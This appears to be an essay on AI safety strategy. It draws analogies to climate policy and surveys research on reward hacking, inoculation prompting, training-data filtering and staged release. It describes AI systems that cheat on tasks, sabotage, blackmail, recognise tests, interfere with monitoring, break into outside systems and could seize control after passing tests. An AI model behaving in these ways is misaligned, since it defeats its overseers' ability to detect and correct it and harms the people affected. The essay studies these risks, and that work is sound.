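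Hysteresis is less of a problem for AI than for ice sheets, because no one can restore the climate to an earlier state. A model that has learned to cheat may go on cheating after its developers close the loophole, but they can keep copies from earlier in training and restart from one of those.

### Models that learn to cheat

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts at a task and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scoring has a loophole, the model may learn to get a high score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a program may write one that quits before the tests can run.

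In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks of the kind that the company uses to train its products. The training rewarded cheating on these tasks, and the model's misbehaviour spread beyond them. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the model misbehaved in all the team's evaluations, for instance by cooperating with malicious users and committing sabotage.

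*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that after safety training in the style of ordinary chat, the misbehaviour disappeared in chat-style tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools.

Preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting all worked better. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad character in general, and that the instruction breaks this association.

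Of the three remedies, only preventing the cheating is a reduction in the sense used for the climate. Varied safety training is an addition. It succeeded where chat-style training had failed, so the failure of chat-style training is not evidence against additions in general. Inoculation, which leaves the cheating in place but changes what the model learns from it, has no counterpart in the climate case.

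Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They took 103 coding problems and made the test cases wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. As the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more in unrelated tests. This misbehaviour stayed low when they closed the loopholes or used an inoculation prompt.

An earlier attempt by Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, gave a less clear result. They trained several other open models, which learned to cheat reliably but only sometimes became misaligned in other ways. Inoculation brought no measurable benefit, though they agreed with a commenter that low rates of misbehaviour and wide error bars made this hard to interpret. Closing the loopholes is the safest of these remedies because it does not depend on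 how the model interprets its own cheating, but developers have to find the loopholes first.

### Additions that hide the problem

Jose and Stastny also tried something much closer to an offset. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model seemed to accept this, since it defended the idea in debates and approved of its own cheating.

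After the model trained on the documents learned to cheat, however, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen them. Its overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the association between cheating and misalignment that they were meant to break. The same method did create a new association, between cheating and ethical reasoning that judges actions by their results. The effect may not be general, since they used one model and one set of tasks, but anyone who had judged the documents by questioning the model would have concluded that they worked.

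Dubiński and colleagues looked for hidden misbehaviour more directly by training GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful conversations and code with deliberate security flaws. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was flawed code, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. When they told it to format its answers like Python code, which resembled the flawed examples, 25 percent of the answers were misaligned.

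Training on the conversations after the flawed code worked much better than training on both together. After 10,000 conversations, only 0.41 percent of answers in the code format were misaligned. That is still about ten times the rate in the standard format, but it suggests that later training can remove most of a fault rather than only hide it.

The remaining misbehaviour is hard to find because a tester has to guess what brings it out, and some of the cues are strange. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on data that normally led them to adopt the persona of Hitler, but added an inoculation prompt about taking on unexpected characters. When they tested the trained models without a prompt, the persona almost vanished. It came back when they used the same prompt, and often even when they told the model *never* to adopt an unexpected character. Inoculation left less of this misbehaviour,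 though still some, in separate experiments closer to the way companies train their products, where models learned from their own answers or from written reasoning.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can also remove a cause, such as text about dangerous biology, before training starts. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed about 8 percent of the documents from the main training data to exclude such text, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Compared with models trained on unfiltered data, these did much worse on questions about biology that might help someone make a weapon, and equally well on unrelated subjects.

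The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of it, whereas earlier safeguards, added after training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps of further training.

A second comparison resembles termination shock. O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's processing of a forbidden topic, to models that had learned the biology. They then trained these models further on harmless encyclopedia articles. The safeguard quickly stopped working, and the knowledge, which the models had never lost, reappeared. Training on the same articles did not affect the filtered models.

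Filtering a model's training data does not stop the model from using information it is given later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer to a question, it used the passage well. Circuit breaking helped against this, so the two methods worked best together, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passages.

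The advantage of removing material from training data may grow with model size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text word by word instead of in whole documents. Their largest filtered models were only as good at medicine as unfiltered models trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. The filtered models could still learn to respond properly to medical questions, which answers the worry that a model has to know a dangerous subject to handle it safely.

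For behaviour, as opposed to knowledge, an addition has beaten removal. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether models misbehave partly because they have read so much about AI systems that misbehave. They trained models of the same size on different selections of text, and gave them questions with one well-behaved answer and one misaligned one:

| Training text | Misaligned answers, questions covered by the added documents | Misaligned answers, other questions |
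|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The added stories made up only about 1 percent of the text, and filtering the text as well helped little more. After the same further training, and when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on stories about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model.

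Choosing between two written answers is very different from acting on them, though. Jose and Stastny report that OpenAI's follow-up to this work, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, found that the benefits often did not survive further training or carry over to more realistic tests. Tice and colleagues also found, surprisingly, that after further training the model trained on extra stories of bad AI did better than the unfiltered one, so removing bad examples is not always an improvement.

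Filtering training data works better for removing dangerous knowledge than for removing a tendency to deceive. A model that has never read how to grow a virus can't easily work it out, so removing the text removes the ability. But a tendency to deceive can come from many sources, including stories about people, and removing the discussion of AI leaves most of them in place. It also leaves the model with no example of what it should do instead.

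The results therefore support removing dangerous knowledge before training and closing loopholes before a model learns to use them, but not a general rule that removal is safer. For a model's general conduct, they favour training that covers the conditions in which it will be used. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, found that training on realistic scenarios in some fields improved behaviour in others, and Li and colleagues found that their documents about a model's intended values reduced misbehaviour in agentic tests. But Kutasov and colleagues showed that a model can pass a test because its training resembled that test, so the evidence has to come from conditions that the training left out.

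Of the possible reductions, granting fewer permissions best fits the five-premise argument. If an agent passed its tests without internet access, withholding access keeps it within the tested range. Without access, it can't attack a stranger's software project, whatever it has learned. But the developer has to check that the restriction works, since some of the Claude models that broke into outside systems were supposed to have no connection. The restriction also makes the agent less useful, so users may be tempted to give it access anyway.

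### The first critical try

Some researchers think that no amount of testing will be enough for the most capable systems. They expect that developers will eventually build an AI system, or a group of them, that could permanently take control away from people if it tried. They call this the first critical try, because if the system did try, nobody would be able to correct the mistake.

They argue that before deployment, developers can safely test only a system that could not take control, and that this makes the tests a poor guide to how a more capable system would behave. If the tested system reasons well, it will predict that an attempt to take control would fail, so it has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are. A more capable system would not have that reason. A prisoner's good behavior on an escorted visit to the dentist likewise shows very little about what he would do alone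 at an airport with a passport.

The argument is about whether people will learn enough from weaker systems, not whether they will learn anything. Mars Observer's engineers, for example, had learned a great deal but had not learned about the valves. The two sides have often talked past each other. Critics complain that pessimists slide from "there is only one critical try" to "experiments can't teach us anything", and pessimists complain that critics refute only the second claim.

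The most direct reply is that a change of conditions need not matter. A machine built in one country usually works in another. Every new deployment differs from the tests in some respect, so a pessimist has to explain why this difference would change the system's behaviour. One plausible explanation is that the system could now succeed in taking control, but this applies only if it has goals that control would serve and plans far enough ahead to wait for the chance. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training produces such systems.

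Another reply is that people would get warnings. AI systems are likely to be able to deceive people clumsily before they can do it well. A system that expected its developers to replace it might also try even with a 10 percent chance of success. On this view, failures would grow gradually, and a disaster would happen only after people had ignored many warnings.

Pessimists answer that developers may respond to a warning by making the visible problem rarer without removing its cause. The product then becomes usable again, the remaining misbehaviour is harder to detect, and the developers move on to a more capable model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a mild example. It almost never blackmailed anyone in tests but misbehaved more often in unfamiliar situations.

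Suppose that there is a 10 percent chance that a new system would seize control if it had a good opportunity, and that a safe system always passes its tests. How far a clean set of tests should reassure people depends on how likely a dangerous system would be to give itself away:

| Chance that a dangerous system fails the tests | Chance that a system is dangerous after it passes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
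| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The rows near the top of this table fit the expectation that dangerous systems will wait for their opportunity, and those near the bottom fit the expectation that early attempts will be clumsy. More tests of the same kind help only if a system that passed the earlier ones might still fail a later one. Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved quite openly in its tests, which is evidence for the lower rows, but the newer models are better at recognising tests, which is evidence for the upper ones.

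### Whether a failure would be final

People would still be able to respond to some alignment failures. If a model cheats on its tasks or misunderstands its instructions, people can notice the damage and repair it. The critical try comes when a system is first able to take control, and even then people lose control only if the system attempts to take it.

People might also prevent any single system from becoming that powerful, by improving their defences and spreading power widely. This gets harder if the defences rely on AI. If it takes one advanced system to monitor another, no system could take control alone, but all of them together might. They might not even have to cooperate, because a war could weaken governments so much that several systems, each acting for itself, could permanently take power from people.

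A more hopeful proposal is to proceed in small steps. People would align a system only slightly more capable than themselves, which would help align a slightly better successor, and so on. But errors can accumulate. If alignment had a 98 percent chance of surviving each step, independently of the others, it would have about a 67 percent chance of surviving 20 steps and less than an even chance of surviving 35. This assumes that no later system finds and repairs an inherited fault, though a system that has inherited a fault may be poorly suited to finding it.

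An AI system that tried to take control would also face a one-shot problem, as Germany did in 1940. Unfamiliar conditions would make its task harder too, and it might fail. But the two sides' positions are not equal, because people would have no second chance if the attempt succeeded, and even if it failed, they might later build another system with the same fault.

### Catching and correcting mistakes

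Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, from 2025, proposes a way to develop AI without fully understanding alignment. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model and examine it with many methods, such as trying to provoke bad behaviour and inspecting its internal activity. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. When the signs stop appearing, they begin to release the model and continue to monitor it.

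This proposal relies on the fact that AI models, unlike the climate, can be copied and saved. Its main assumption is that some known method would expose a dangerously misaligned model before it did irreversible harm. Anthropic also assumes that existing training methods can produce a well-aligned model at least some of the time, and that a reliable theory of alignment will not arrive soon enough to use instead. The proposal covers systems about as capable as human experts. Anthropic expects its assumptions to start failing for systems that reason much better than people do.

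Repeating the process until a model passes creates a problem that a single test does not have. Suppose that each attempt at training has some chance of producing an aligned model, that aligned models always pass, and that the developers keep trying until one passes. The chance that the model they end up with is misaligned is then:

| Chance that each attempt is aligned | If the tests miss 10% of misaligned models | If the tests miss 1% |
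|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 20% | 29% | 4% |

How much a passed test should reassure developers depends on how good their training methods are, which nobody knows. If the methods are good, tests that miss one misaligned model in ten are fairly reassuring. If the methods are poor, a model released after passing the same tests still has a 29 percent chance of being misaligned, because the developers discard most of their misaligned models but release the ones the tests miss.

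The table assumes that each attempt is independent of the earlier ones. Developers will do better than it suggests if they find and remove the real cause, and worse if they accidentally teach the model to pass the tests. Anthropic thinks that developers with a full set of varied methods might repeat the loop thousands of times without weakening those methods much, but that a handful of attempts could be too many for developers with only two or three methods and bad luck.

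The benefit of combining methods therefore depends largely on how different they are. If six methods each independently missed 30 percent of misaligned models, a misaligned model would get past all six only 0.07 percent of the time. A 1 percent chance of a weakness common to all six would raise that figure to about 1 percent. Most behavioural tests could share such a weakness if a model learned to recognise every artificial situation, though perhaps inspections of its internal activity would not. A model might also interfere with the monitoring itself. Its developers would then lose their means of detecting and correcting a fault, as Viking 1's operators did when they lost the antenna.

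Anthropic argued that thorough testing before release might have caught essentially every natural case of misalignment researchers had seen. That was a fair reason to invest in tests, but those cases involved weaker systems than the ones the plan is meant for. Testing a capable agent can also be dangerous in itself if the test environment is not properly sealed. In the incidents of July 2026, some of the models that the UK AI Security Institute was testing acted against real outsiders.

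### Who has to show that it is safe

As with the climate, who bears the burden of proof depends on the starting point. If the starting point is a world without the new system, the developer has to show that releasing it is safe. If it is the present race between developers, a pause is the intervention, and those who want one have to show that it would not make matters worse.

Anthropic's reasons for not waiting are of the second kind. It says that developers "can't count on being able to wait", because understanding alignment properly could take many years, while there is little regulation and competitors continue their work. It also cites the benefits people would forgo by waiting, including the help advanced AI could give safety research.

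Suppose that releasing a system now carries a 5 percent risk of disaster, and that two more years of work would cut this to 2 percent. During those years, however, a less careful rival may release a system of its own with a 10 percent risk. If the chance of that is q, then waiting carries a risk of

10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 8q

percent. This is below 5 percent as long as q is less than 0.375. A developer who thinks a rival more likely than that to go ahead will conclude that releasing now is safer.

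But the rivals can reason in the same way, and then they all release early, even though waiting would have been safer for all of them. A government that could hold every company back would compare 5 percent with 2 percent. One company's prudent choice is therefore a poor guide for a country, or for several countries acting together.

Opponents of further AI development say that a delay does little harm compared with extinction, and that serious engineers in other fields turn down projects they do not understand. Some would stop at about the level of human ability, where an accident could be large enough to serve as a warning without causing extinction. Countries including China would have to agree to this, and someone would have to recognise that level before developers passed it.

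A pause on this scale would also be new, and it might lead people to continue the work in secret or give an advantage to whoever ignored it. But governments could lift or change a pause that was going badly, even if they could not recover all the lost time. They could not reverse the release of a system able to resist them.

Waiting is worth more when people learn something in the meantime, as with the dam. Someone who thinks that lessons from weaker systems carry over well therefore has a good reason to wait, since each further year of experiments would make the next system safer. People who think the lessons carry over badly can't expect much from those experiments, so their case for waiting depends on a pause producing better theory.

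### Releasing a system in stages

Instead of releasing an AI system to everyone or holding it back, a developer can widen access step by step. This approach suits AI better than most things people have had to test. Small drug trials tend to miss rare harms, but a developer can run 30,000 tests of an AI system, which gives a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses, provided that the tests resemble real use. Every copy of the system starts out the same, so what the developer learns from one applies to all of them, but any fault that the tests miss is also in every copy.

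A developer can easily withdraw a model only while it controls the copies. The International AI Safety Report, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, points out that once anyone can download a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), nobody can recall all the copies. Publishing the weights therefore can't be undone, and users could later modify a system that poses little danger today into a dangerous one. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering is most useful for such models, since no company can monitor their users or screen their outputs.

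Even if a developer withdraws a faulty model promptly, the harm may already have happened or may continue. OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a strongly critical opinion post, argues that the model went on contributing to delusions and suicides after the rollback. The post was written in an afternoon and is weak evidence about causes, but a rollback can still leave a problem in place, because the previous version may have had a milder form of the same fault.

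The number of users is a poor measure of how large a step in deployment is. Release usually begins inside the company, where a few hundred employees may give the system access to the code and computers used to build its successor. Anthropic worries most about sabotage of safety research at this stage. A version that chats with millions of people but can't act for them might be a smaller step. The stages of a release should therefore depend on what the system can do and who could stop it, as well as how many people use it.

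Gradually increasing permissions would reveal a fault that appears whenever the system has access to a tool, but not one that appears only when the system has enough access to succeed, just as small increases in forcing gave no sign of an abrupt threshold. Developers can withhold the most dangerous permissions, such as control over the monitoring itself, from every AI system until they have some evidence besides its good behaviour at earlier stages.
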